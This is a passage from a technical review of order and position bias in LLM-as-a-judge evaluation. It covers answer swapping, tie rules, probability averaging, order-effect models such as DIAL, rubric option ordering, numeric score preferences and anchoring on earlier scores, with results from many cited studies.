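Judging each pair twice, once in each order, doubles the cost and takes the coin out of the result. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) adopts this as its standard procedure after checking three small judges on 1,120 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them, Qwen 3 4B on 44.4% and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%. (One swap is enough because two answers have only two orders. Rubrics with several score options need a larger set of permutations, as *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) points out.)

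When the two verdicts disagree, the usual advice is to call the comparison a tie, as in the handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) follows the same rule with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

This rule cancels the directional effect. In the Bradley–Terry formula with an order term, the odds that A rather than B wins both times are exp(g + b) × exp(g − b) = exp(2g), which doesn't depend on b. In the example, those odds are 32 to 12. The order effect still turns some wins into ties. Without it, 47% of pairs would be ties instead of 56%, but the odds would be the same.

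The tie rule doesn't make the judge better at telling answers apart. If a tie earns half a point, A's expected score is 32% plus half of 56%, or 60%, the same as with random order. The remaining verdicts are more reliable only because the rule counts the others as ties. Applied to Claude Haiku 4.5's news summaries, it would report no difference on about nine pairs in ten, though many of those summaries may well have differed.

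The tie rule can therefore raise or lower measured accuracy, depending largely on how the benchmark scores ties. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* (2026), which shares only its main title with Shi and colleagues' paper, tested the rule on two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the effect varied by model, and judges that reversed themselves more often benefited more. On the adversarial cases in LLMBar, which tests whether judges notice which answer follows the instructions, the rule lowered every judge's accuracy by between 3 and 13 percentage points. One answer in each LLMBar pair is better, so declaring a tie discards a verdict that was often correct.

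A better prompt prevents some of these disagreements. In the same tests, a Claude model's verdicts were ties on 32.8% of pairs with swapping alone, and on 12.5% when the prompt also asked for reasoning and included a rubric.

Some uses need a winner for every comparison. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks the winner at random when the two orders give different results. This is fair on average, but someone reading the results later can't tell which winners the judge chose and which were picked at random unless the program records it.

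### Averaging the probabilities

Two conflicting verdicts can still contain useful information, because the judge may have preferred one answer strongly in one order and the other answer only weakly when the order was swapped. Suppose a judge runs once in each order and assigns answer A a probability of 80% in the first run and 40% in the second. Its verdicts would be A and then B, which a rule that treats conflicting verdicts as ties would score as a tie. Averaging the probabilities first gives A 60%, so A wins.

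Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches, counting a tie as half correct. With Llama 3.1 8B, averaging before choosing raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench. The approaches differ in accuracy only on pairs where the two orders disagree, so the gain came from those pairs. GPT-4o's verdicts changed with answer order less often, and its accuracy rose by at most one percentage point on either benchmark.

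Averaging the probabilities from both answer orders takes the same two calls as the tie rule, but it needs access to token probabilities. Keeping the averaged probability is also better than converting it into a winner. On RewardBench, Llama's mean squared error was 0.265 with a named winner and 0.222 with the averaged probability.

### Estimating the order effect

The plain average, 60% in the example, is still slightly off. A's win rates of 80% and 40% in the two orders correspond to log-odds of 1.386 and −0.405. As with the close pair earlier, the average of these log-odds (0.49) is A's quality advantage, and half their difference (0.90) is the order effect. Without the order effect, A should win with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.49)), or 62%.

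Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIAL* that the plain average is closer to 50% than the corrected probability whenever there is an order effect and a real quality gap. Both favour the same answer, so an evaluator who only wants to know which answer is better can use the plain average, but it understates the size of the gap.

The distortion also stops odds from multiplying along a chain of comparisons. Suppose b is 2, A is better than B by 1, and B is better than C by 1. After averaging over both orders, A beats B and B beats C at odds of 1.57 each. Multiplying these gives odds of 2.46 for A over C, but the averaged verdicts give 2.86. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can't fit all three odds exactly.

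Estimating the correction for one pair takes many runs. If the judge runs ten times in each order and A wins eight times in one order and four in the other, the estimated quality advantage is 0.49, with a standard error of about 0.51. A hundred runs in each order would reduce the standard error to 0.16. Repeated runs don't help if the judge always returns the same verdict, but token probabilities can replace them.

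If evaluators assume that a judge has the same order effect for all pairs, they don't need to show every pair in both orders, because they can also estimate the effect from a loop of comparisons. Suppose A comes before B in one comparison, B before C in another, and C before A in a third, and the first-shown answer wins 60% of the time in each, which is a log-odds of 0.405. The three quality gaps around the loop must add up to zero, so the three log-odds add up to three times the order effect. The order effect is therefore 0.405, and the answers are equally good.

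Some common designs have no such loop. If a leaderboard compares every model only with one baseline and always shows the baseline second, the order effect cannot be distinguished from every model being better than the baseline.

### When the order effect isn't constant

Correcting every pair of answers by the same order effect can create false differences. Suppose A wins 80% of the time when the judge sees it first, which is a log-odds of 1.386. Subtracting the usual order effect of 0.90 leaves A ahead by 0.49. But if the order effect for this pair is 1.386, the answers are equally good and A's remaining lead is an error caused by the correction.

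Judging the pair in both orders avoids having to estimate the order effect from other pairs, but it still assumes that going first helps A as much as it helps B. If going first helps A by 1.2 and B by 0.6, the estimate of A's quality relative to B's will be 0.3 too high, and repeating the runs won't correct this error.

Cai and colleagues tested their model, which assumes one constant order effect per judge, on simulated data in which the effect varied from pair to pair. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the estimated ranking matched the true one. As the standard deviation of the order effect rose from 0 to 1, tau fell from about 0.97 to 0.93. A ranking based only on the simulated human votes had a tau of 0.89.

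That loss is fairly small, but the variation was of a favourable kind because it was random and averaged out to zero for each judge. The errors won't necessarily cancel if the order effect depends on the overall quality of the answers, as Yin and colleagues' results suggest it can.

A similar problem affects the method in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025), which estimates how often a judge errs when the better text comes first and how often it errs when the better text comes second, without knowing which text is better. On short poems, GPT-4.1 mini's error rates were 15.5% and 10.0%. If those rates applied equally to every pair, swapping the order would change the judge's choice on about 22% of pairs, but it did so on 39%. These reversals were probably concentrated among poems of similar quality, where they have little effect on the overall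 ranking that Li used to estimate the rates.

Li also tried a Bradley–Terry model with an order term, but its estimates of that term often landed at the edge of the search range. This wasn't a good test of the model because the search covered only values from 0 to 0.5 and chose the value that made the quality scores most or least spread out, rather than the one that best predicted the verdicts.

### DIAL

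A judge without an order effect can still disagree with people about which answers are good. DIAL handles these two problems separately. It first fits an order effect for each judge, along with that judge's quality score for each model compared. It then removes the order effects and estimates the scores the judges have in common. Finally, it adjusts those shared scores using a limited number of human comparisons.

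The adjustment has two versions. In the simpler one, the human votes only determine how strongly a difference in the shared scores predicts a human preference. In the adaptive one, the votes can change the scores, and DIAL sets the judges' weight by estimating how well each setting would predict a human vote left out of the fit.

Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, with every comparison made in both orders. The answers and human votes came from MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena (where the public votes on chatbot answers) and PandaLM, a set of instruction-following comparisons. To test DIAL's order correction, the researchers discarded 95% of the swapped verdicts from the five judges that contradicted themselves most, including Claude Haiku 4.5. A method that pooled all the verdicts and ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes. Adding eight artificial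 judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time also made a version of DIAL without the order term perform worse. The full version stayed stable on all three benchmarks.

These tests deliberately used unbalanced orders. With balanced data, averaging roughly rescales the quality scores without changing the ranking, so the order term should matter less to someone who already judges every pair in both orders.

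DIAL also ranked 20 Chatbot Arena models well with so few human votes that those votes alone sometimes gave no usable estimate. The human-adjustment step may not explain this result, though. Cai and colleagues gave the same order-corrected scores to an existing method, AtC, and its tau was within 0.013 of adaptive DIAL's wherever AtC could produce a ranking. With 3,200 human votes, AtC's tau was slightly higher.

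Correcting for answer order didn't remove the judges' other disagreements with people. The judges' shared ranking fit human votes on non-English prompts so poorly that a statistical test rejected it in every usable trial with the full set of votes. Fitting the judges' ranking to non-English prompts alone fixed this. DIAL also leaves out ties. Because it scores whole models, it can't establish whether a particular answer deserved to win.

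### Telling the judge to ignore the order

Adding an instruction against order bias to the prompt takes almost no effort, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends it alongside swapping the order of the answers. The pairwiseLLM tests show that order effects persist despite such instructions. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing* describes the tests, which used 190 pairs made from 20 short passages about why writing is hard to grade. Eleven models ran in 15 configurations, some with reasoning and some without, under five prompts.

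All five prompts discouraged judging by order. One told the model to imagine the samples shuffled, and another said the order was random. Averaged over the 15 configurations, consistency ranged from 87.0% for the worst prompt to 89.4% for the best. The choice of prompt mattered more for some models. Kimi K2 was consistent on 79.5% of pairs with one prompt and 94.2% with another. The best prompt for Kimi K2 was the worst for Qwen 3 235B, which was consistent on 76.8% of pairs with it.

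In 63 of the 75 combinations of prompt and configuration, the judge picked the second sample more often than the first. The rate of picking the first sample ranged from 38% to 58%, which understates the bias. Because the prompts didn't allow ties, the direction of the flips can be calculated from the published rates. All 44 of Qwen 3's flips under its worst prompt favoured the second sample, as did 39 of GPT-5.1's 40 flips under the fifth prompt with reasoning on. Random noise would have split the flips much more evenly.

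These tests can't show how much the instructions helped, because every prompt included them. Claude Haiku 4.5 was consistent on 86% to 94% of pairs here without reasoning or a written explanation, so the lack of these can't by itself explain why its consistency collapsed on the news summaries. But many of the pairs in these tests were easy, because the passages had been written to span a wide range of quality.

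### Reasoning before the verdict

The pairwiseLLM tests also ran four models with reasoning on and off. Averaged over the five prompts, reasoning raised the consistency of Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 by one to two percentage points each, while GPT-5.1's consistency fell from 87.9% to 83.9%. The Claude models also ran at a higher temperature with reasoning on, so their results don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Still, the comparison gives little support to the handbook's advice that a detailed rationale reduces reliance on position.

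Wang and colleagues studied the same question by measuring how far the judge's probabilities moved after a swap. They reported both the average difference and the average squared difference, which gives large changes more weight. For GPT-4o choosing between two answers on RewardBench, the average difference was almost the same with a written explanation (0.086) as without one (0.087), but the average squared difference was 0.083 with an explanation and 0.037 without.

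With the explanation, the two measures were nearly equal, which happens when most judgments stay the same and a few reverse completely. Without the explanation, more of the changes were partial. Partial changes are easier to correct because averaging the probabilities from both orders can still show which answer the judge favoured overall. After a complete reversal, the two orders cancel out and the average favours neither answer.

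Less extreme position bias didn't always mean more accurate verdicts. Removing the explanation reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at choosing between two RewardBench answers from 74.2% to 68.6%, even after averaging over both orders. Asking the model to score both answers in the same prompt worked better. Without an explanation, this format was 76.8% accurate, and swapping the answers changed its result by 0.163 on average, compared with 0.329 when the model only chose a winner. These results again come from 2024 models writing short explanations.

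### Panels and training

A panel of judges needs one call per member, or two if each member sees both orders. It can reduce errors that differ between members, but a majority vote doesn't remove a shared preference for one position. All three judges in Zhang and colleagues' summary tests tended to favor the second summary, so a panel of them would probably have favored it too. Showing each order to half the panel can offset this bias, but only partially if some members have stronger order effects than others. Weighting members by reliability doesn't guarantee that the order effects cancel either.

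Judges share other errors as well. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested panels built by running one judge several times. On LLMBar, the correlation between errors was at least 0.94 for Qwen 3 judges and about 0.7 for MiniMax judges, where 0 would mean independent errors. Going from one vote to five raised Qwen 3 1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models also improved less than they would have if their errors were independent. The paper didn't measure whether panels reduce position bias. Stronger judges did show less of it, with Qwen 3 1.7B flipping on 32% of pairs and the MiniMax judges on 12% to 15%.

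Developers can also train a judge to give the same verdict in both orders. This moves the extra computation from each comparison to the training run and requires access to the model's weights. Training only for consistency is risky, because a judge could become consistent by calling everything a tie or always choosing the longer answer. The training data must therefore also include pairs with a known better answer, and evaluators still need to test the trained judge on new tasks in both orders.

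## Order effects within rubrics and rating scales

Order effects can occur even when a judge grades one answer at a time, because the rubric lists its scores in an order. In the rubric for the ice question, the description of a 1 comes first, the description of a 5 comes last, and the judge has to choose one of the five. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* treats this as a multiple-choice question in which the judge may favour an option because of its place in the list.

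Bias toward a score's position in the list is harder to notice than position bias in a comparison. When the scores are listed from 1 to 5, a judge that prefers the last option will give many 5s, but so will a lenient judge or one grading good answers. An evaluator who always lists the scores in that order can't tell which of these explains the high scores.

### Ten orderings of one rubric

The study separates them by moving the descriptions around while each keeps its own number. A description worth 4 is still worth 4 if it comes first. The ten orderings are five rotations of the usual list and five rotations of the reversed one:

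| Usual direction | Reversed |
| --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 |
| 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 5, 4, 3 |
| 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 |

The judge grades the same answer under ten orderings of the scores, with every score appearing exactly twice in each position, and the researchers count the positions it picks. A judge that ignores order and thinks the answer deserves a 4 will pick the 4 every time, so it will pick each position twice, or 20% of the time. The same is true for any other score, so the quality of the answers doesn't change this rate. If a judge picks the last position 30% of the time, the extra 10 percentage points come from position bias.

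(The five rotations on the left would already balance the positions. The reversed ones also change each option's neighbours, since 4 usually follows 3 on the left and 5 on the right.)

Averaging the ten scores cancels the push toward high or low scores, but it doesn't recover the score an unbiased judge would have given. Suppose a judge picks the right score 80% of the time and the last one listed the other 20%. When 5 is listed last, an answer that deserves a 4 averages 4.2 and one that deserves a 2 averages 2.6. Across the ten orderings, the score listed last averages 3, so the answers average 3.8 and 2.2. The upward shift is gone, but the answers are still 1.6 points apart when they should be 2 apart.

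Both methods also put the answers in the same order with the same spacing, so removing this judge's bias would not change the correlation between its average scores and human scores.

### Opposite preferences in different judges

The study tested six open-weight judges, mostly at temperature 0, on four datasets. MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench each supplied 320 chatbot answers. The other two, HANNA (96 stories scored on six criteria) and SummEval (400 summaries scored on four), have human ratings. The table shows how often each judge picked the first and last of five options on these two datasets.

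| Judge | HANNA, first | HANNA, last | SummEval, first | SummEval, last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 26.4% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 19.2% | 20.6% | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 21.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 17.4% | 24.3% | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.3% | 24.9% | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.9% | 29.3% | 11.5% | 31.4% |

On SummEval, Gemma 3 27B chose the last option almost three times as often as the first, while GPT-OSS 20B clearly favored the first. Each model's bias had the same direction on all four datasets. Every judge received the same prompts, so the direction depends on the model. When scores are listed in the usual order from 1 to 5, a bias toward the last option raises a judge's scores and a bias toward the first lowers them. Model size does not reliably predict the strength of the bias, since the larger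 Gemma was more biased than the smaller one and the larger GPT-OSS was less biased.

The researchers also fitted a model similar to the Bradley–Terry formula with an order term. In this model, the odds of picking an option depend on how well its description fits the answer, the judge's general tendency to give that score, and a term for the option's position. The position terms had a standard deviation of 0.72 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.15 for GPT-OSS 120B. A position whose term is one standard deviation above average therefore multiplies an option's odds by about 2.1 for Gemma and 1.2 for GPT-OSS. Effects of this size can easily decide between a 3 and a 4 when the two scores are nearly tied, but they will rarely turn a clear 1 into a 5.

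Changing the number of options didn't remove the bias. Five of the six judges were more biased with two options than with five. Gemma 3 27B's bias on HANNA and SummEval also rose from about 0.15 with five options to 0.22 with nine, on a scale where 0 means the judge picks all positions equally often and 1 means it always picks the same one.

Most prompt changes did little to reduce order effects. Telling the judge to ignore the order, as all the pairwiseLLM prompts did in some form, reduced the spread of the position terms by only about 1%. Checking the options step by step reduced it by 8%, while writing the rubric as prose increased it by 21%. Adding worked reference points for the two ends of the scale reduced it most, by about a third. Position still had a statistically significant effect in 11 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset.

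Raising the temperature did not change the bias either. On HANNA, GPT-OSS 20B's bias roughly halved when reasoning effort went from low to medium, but high effort did not reduce it further.

### The order of the criteria

Some prompts ask for scores on several criteria at once, such as coherence, relevance and fluency, and give a range for each without describing the individual scores. For these prompts, the study rotated the list of criteria in the same way, using 12 orderings for HANNA's six criteria and eight for SummEval's four.

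A criterion's position affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The gap between a criterion's mean scores in its highest- and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points on the 5-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.8. Qwen 3.5 9B, for example, scored a story's engagement 0.52 points above its usual level when that criterion came first and 0.25 below it when it came fourth.

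GPT-OSS 120B had almost no preference among score options, but its scores on one HANNA criterion still shifted by 0.54 points when the order of the criteria changed. Passing a test for one kind of order bias is therefore weak evidence that a judge lacks the other. The scores a judge has already written for earlier criteria may influence its later scores, but rotating the criteria can't by itself confirm this cause.

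Grading each criterion in a separate call avoids the problem, because each prompt contains only one criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source grading framework that does this by default. Grading a HANNA story this way takes six calls, half as many as the full set of rotations.

Another approach is to turn the rubric into a fixed checklist. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, had GPT-4o mini grade with the criteria in their original order and then in reverse. Reversing the order changed agreement with human scores less for their checklist method than for methods that used the raw rubric more directly. But the checklist method also adjusts its output using 200 human-scored examples, which could account for some of its stability. Agreement can also stay the same while many individual scores change.

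### Reversed rubrics and new labels

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how many individual scores change. They started with the usual list from 1 to 5, then changed one thing at a time. Two versions put the descriptions in descending or random order. Two others kept the order but replaced the digits with letter grades from E to A or Roman numerals from i to v. Five judges graded answers from four datasets at temperature 0. These are the shares of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, the largest dataset, with 2,780 answers:

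| Judge | Descending order | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |

Most of these changes were small, and the scores that changed moved by 1.1 to 1.2 points on average. But changing the labels alone could affect many scores. Switching to Roman numerals changed 52% of Qwen 3 32B's scores on MT-Bench, compared with 28% for letters.

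The changes often didn't reduce agreement with human scores. Descending order changed nearly half of Qwen 3 8B's scores on BiGGen Bench, yet its rank correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.509 to 0.522. The correlation also rose for the other four judges. On FLASK, another dataset with human scores, it rose for three judges and fell for two. So the usual order isn't especially accurate, and many scores can change without lowering the correlation. An evaluator who compares scores with a cut score would still notice the changes.

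Li and colleagues recommend deliberately departing from convention by listing scores in descending order or labelling them with letters or Roman numerals. Testing these changes on the judge in question would be safer, because their effects vary. Letters improved DeepSeek-V3's agreement with people on both human-scored datasets, but Roman numerals lowered Qwen 3 32B's agreement on both.

The larger problem is that the study has no repeat runs to show how many scores would have changed anyway. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter. They reversed the meaning of the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor, then converted the results back to the usual scale. They also ran the original prompt twice.

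On BiGGen Bench, the reversal changed 30.0% of GPT-4o mini's scores and 20.0% of GPT-5 mini's. Repeating the prompt unchanged changed 5.8% of GPT-4o mini's scores and 19.2% of GPT-5 mini's. Most of the changes for GPT-4o mini therefore came from the reversal, while nearly all of those for GPT-5 mini could be noise, although the margin of error allows for a real effect of up to 10 percentage points. The effects in the table above are probably mostly real, particularly the 46% for Qwen 3 8B, but are likely smaller than they look.

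### Preferences for particular numbers

A judge may also favor a particular number wherever it appears. Rotating the rubric doesn't remove this preference, because each description keeps its number. A judge that favors 4s can pick the 4 in all ten orderings and show no position bias.

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, estimate a judge's preference for certain numbers by asking it for random numbers within the scoring range. If it produces 4 too often, for example, they lower the probability of a 4 when it grades. They tested five small open models. Including the grading instructions in the request for random numbers worked best on summaries, raising the average rank correlation with human coherence scores from 0.34 to 0.38 and roughly halving the squared error. It barely helped on ratings of chatbot answers.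 The preferred numbers depended on the model, the task and the range, so a correction measured on one scale may not suit another.

The choice of scale can change a score even when the text and the quality being measured stay the same. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models score human-written texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity. They varied the number of points on the scale, whether it included negative numbers, and whether it allowed decimals. Changing one of these shifted scores by about a tenth of the scale on average and moved about 20% of texts between the low, middle and high thirds. Adding a detailed rubric didn't make the scores more stable.

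Some of this movement is unavoidable, because a text scored 30% of the way up a fine scale has to move to 0%, 50% or 100% on a three-point scale. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a 4 out of 5 and an 8 out of 10 from the same judge mean the same thing.

### Bias removal and averaging

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* also tested whether varying the option order brings scores closer to human ones. The model graded each answer ten times under each of three methods: the ten balanced orderings, ten random orderings, and the usual order repeated ten times. The researchers averaged each set of ten scores and correlated the averages with human ratings.

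The balanced method did detectably better than the repeated one in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by as much as 0.083, and never did detectably worse. The researchers conclude that varying the order helps mainly when the judge is strongly biased. GPT-OSS 20B fits this well, gaining 0.075 on HANNA and 0.083 on SummEval, while the nearly unbiased GPT-OSS 120B gained about 0.02 on each. Other results fit less well. Gemma 3 27B had the strongest bias on SummEval but gained only 0.027 there, while Qwen 3.5 27B had a fairly mild bias on HANNA and gained 0.076.

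The fit may be loose partly because the balanced method does more than cancel position bias. It also averages over differing readings, which reduces random error and breaks ties.

Repeating the usual order ten times was meant to control for the effect of averaging, but at temperature 0 the ten readings are nearly identical, so averaging them changes little. Their average captured only 8% of the gain from the balanced orderings. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of removing bias. Qwen 3.5 9B's results suggest that averaging can help by itself. Its correlation with human ratings on HANNA rose from 0.22 to 0.31 at higher temperatures, where its readings varied more, even though its position bias stayed the same.

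Random orderings did about as well as balanced ones, with no clear difference in 10 of the 12 combinations. The researchers take this as a sign that the gain comes from averaging, but it is weak evidence because random orderings also cancel position bias on average. A better control would average several scores from the usual order, sampled at a higher temperature so that they vary.

Kim and colleagues ran a similar control for reversed scales. They compared the average of one normal and one reversed reading with the average of two normal readings and the average of two reversed ones. In 20 combinations of judge and benchmark, the mixed average never clearly beat both of the others. On RewardBench, mixing raised the accuracy of Gemma 4 31B by 2.8 percentage points over two normal readings but only 0.2 points over two reversed ones, so the gain may have come from the judge doing better with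 the reversed scale rather than from correcting a bias.

For an evaluator who only wants better scores, the source of the gain matters less than the number of readings it takes. Three of the balanced orderings captured 70% of the improvement and five captured 87%. Since random orderings work about as well, a few shuffled readings should be enough for most of these judges.

The order of the options can still skew a grade when they are shuffled and read only once, just as order can skew a single comparison in random order. Li and colleagues advise against random order for this kind of grading, although it gave GPT-4o its best correlation with human scores on BiGGen Bench. Rao and Callison-Burch shuffle the options by default. Turning shuffling off lowered exact agreement with the reference labels by 0.4 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 4.3 for GPT-5.4 nano, and raised it by 4.6 for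 Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each setting only once, and Llama's agreement with the labels was no better than chance, so these results don't establish whether one shuffle helps.

### Changes in the top-ranked answer

Small changes in score can change which answer wins. For MT-Bench, Vicuna Bench and SummEval, the balanced-order study ranked four candidate answers to each prompt twice, with the balanced orderings and with the usual order. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Both extremes came from GPT-OSS 20B, 15% on MT-Bench and 41% on SummEval. This matters to a developer who generates several answers and keeps the best one, or who trains a model on the judge's scores.

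Position bias probably isn't the main cause of all these changes. GPT-OSS 120B had hardly any, yet its top answer changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Ties may explain some of the changes. Four answers scored in whole numbers from 1 to 5 will often share the top score, especially when the ten readings are nearly identical. Averages over ten orderings rarely tie. If two answers both get a 4 under the usual order but average 4.1 and 3.9 under the balanced one, whether the winner changes depends on how the researchers broke the tie, which the paper doesn't explain. Counting only the prompts with a single winner under both methods would give a better estimate of how often the order changes a real preference.

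## Anchoring on earlier scores and labels

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the share of African countries in the United Nations. People who saw a 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw a 65 estimated 45%, even though the number was irrelevant to the question. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) recounts the experiment and adds that anchoring also occurs in courtroom sentencing, negotiations and property valuation, and that awareness, expertise and incentives to be accurate don't remove it.

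Psychologists measure anchoring with an anchor index, which divides the difference between the two groups' answers by the difference between their anchors. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the answers differ by as much as the anchors do. In the wheel experiment, the index is 20/55, or 0.36. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual human range at about 0.4 to 0.6. One explanation for anchoring is that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. Another is that the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it.

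A model judge can meet an anchor in several ways:

- In a revision loop, the prompt may include the score of the previous draft.
- In a pipeline, a label from an earlier classifier may arrive with the text.
- A reference answer in the prompt may have a mark attached.
- A judge that scores several criteria in one response has its own earlier scores in view.
- A judge that grades many answers in one conversation has its verdicts on the earlier ones in view.

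### Random scores from an earlier round

To test the revision loop, Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 20 answers of "competent but not exceptional" quality, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight judges scored each answer from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the pass mark, under each of three prompts. The plain prompt contained the task, the answer and the rubric. The second added a statement that the answer was a revision, and the third also included an attempt number and a "prior score".

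The prior score was a random number between 0 and 3.99, so it had no connection with the answer. It was always below the pass mark because in a real loop an answer that passes isn't graded again. The judges weren't told that the number was random. The researchers made 100 calls for every combination of judge, answer, condition and temperature (four settings), or 192,000 in total, and got 185,271 valid responses. The table compares the third prompt with the plain one.

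| Judge | Change in mean score | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.19 |

The 95% interval for the change in score lies below zero for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, though only barely for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B. The fall in acceptance doesn't closely match the change in score, because it depends on how many scores started near 4.0. The two small increases at the bottom of the table are within the margin of error.

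The evidence is narrower than the number of responses suggests, because there were only 20 answers. Calling a judge a hundred times on the same answer gives a precise estimate for that answer only. Claude Sonnet 4.5's interval runs from −1.14 to −0.25, so its reaction must have varied a lot between texts. Code review scores barely changed (−0.05 on average), while the average change for the other three kinds of task was between −0.28 and −0.34. Temperature made no clear difference.

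Plain scores close to 5 had little room to rise, but that can't fully explain the drop. Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 combinations of judge and task with a plain average between 3.0 and 4.5. The score fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23.

### A pull toward the number, or a reaction to its presence

If the earlier score acts as a numerical anchor, a 1.0 should lower the new score more than a 3.9 does. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this using GPT-4.1's token probabilities on one creative-writing answer, chosen because it showed a strong effect. With no earlier score in the prompt, the first digit of the new score was a 5 with probability 92.6% and a 4 with probability 7.4%. Adding an earlier score raised the probability of a 4 to practically 100%, with almost no difference between earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. They call this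 pattern threshold-like because the presence of an earlier score mattered much more than its value.

The first digit is a coarse measure, though. The judge's mean score was 4.36 when it could see an earlier score, so it was writing decimals after the 4, and a lower anchor could have reduced the decimal without changing the first digit. The mean also dropped from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt only described the answer as a revision, so part of the drop to 4.36 can occur without showing the judge an earlier score.

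On another answer, a summary about relativity, GPT-4.1 behaved much more like the people watching the wheel. Each additional point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27. The score without an anchor was 4.245 and the anchors averaged 2.475, so moving 27% of the way toward each anchor would lower the score by 0.47 on average. The actual drop was 0.43. Two hand-picked answers can't establish which pattern is typical. In the same test on three Llama models, scores shifted slightly for the 3B version and hardly at all for the larger two.

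### Wrong labels in a compliance system

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier, Llama 3 8B, had classified 219 correctly and 222 incorrectly. GPT-4.1 then judged all 441 again.

On the 222 errors, GPT-4.1 found the right label 21.6% of the time when it couldn't see the old one and 11.3% of the time when it could. Describing the case as a revision without showing the old label did not lower accuracy (23.0%). On the other 219 messages, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without a label, 17 switched to the wrong label it was shown. The test didn't include a plain rerun, so a few of those might have changed anyway,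 but the direction of the effect is clear enough.

### What the design can't separate

Compared with the revision-only prompt, the prompt with the earlier score also adds an attempt count and sets everything out in a block of metadata. A judge might become stricter because this is the fourth attempt, or because the block looks like a record of failure. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a matched prompt containing an irrelevant number. Replacing "Prior score: 2.3" with "Prior score: not recorded" in one version and "Ticket number: 2.3" in another would do much to separate the effect of the score from that of its surroundings.

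The lack of high earlier scores is probably a bigger gap in the evidence than the attempt count. Every earlier score was a failing one, so the results could reflect either anchoring on that score or a general tendency to grade resubmitted work more harshly. Only anchoring predicts that an earlier score of 5 would raise the new score.

Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, tested both favourable and unfavourable claims on three models that return a score or a choice without writing any text. In one test, the models picked the funnier of two jokes. The request included an instruction to judge only the text and a statement that 80% of previous readers had preferred one joke and 20% the other. When the researchers swapped the two percentages, one of the models, Perplexity Decider, changed its choice on 40.4% of pairs,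 compared with 0.08% when they repeated an unchanged request.

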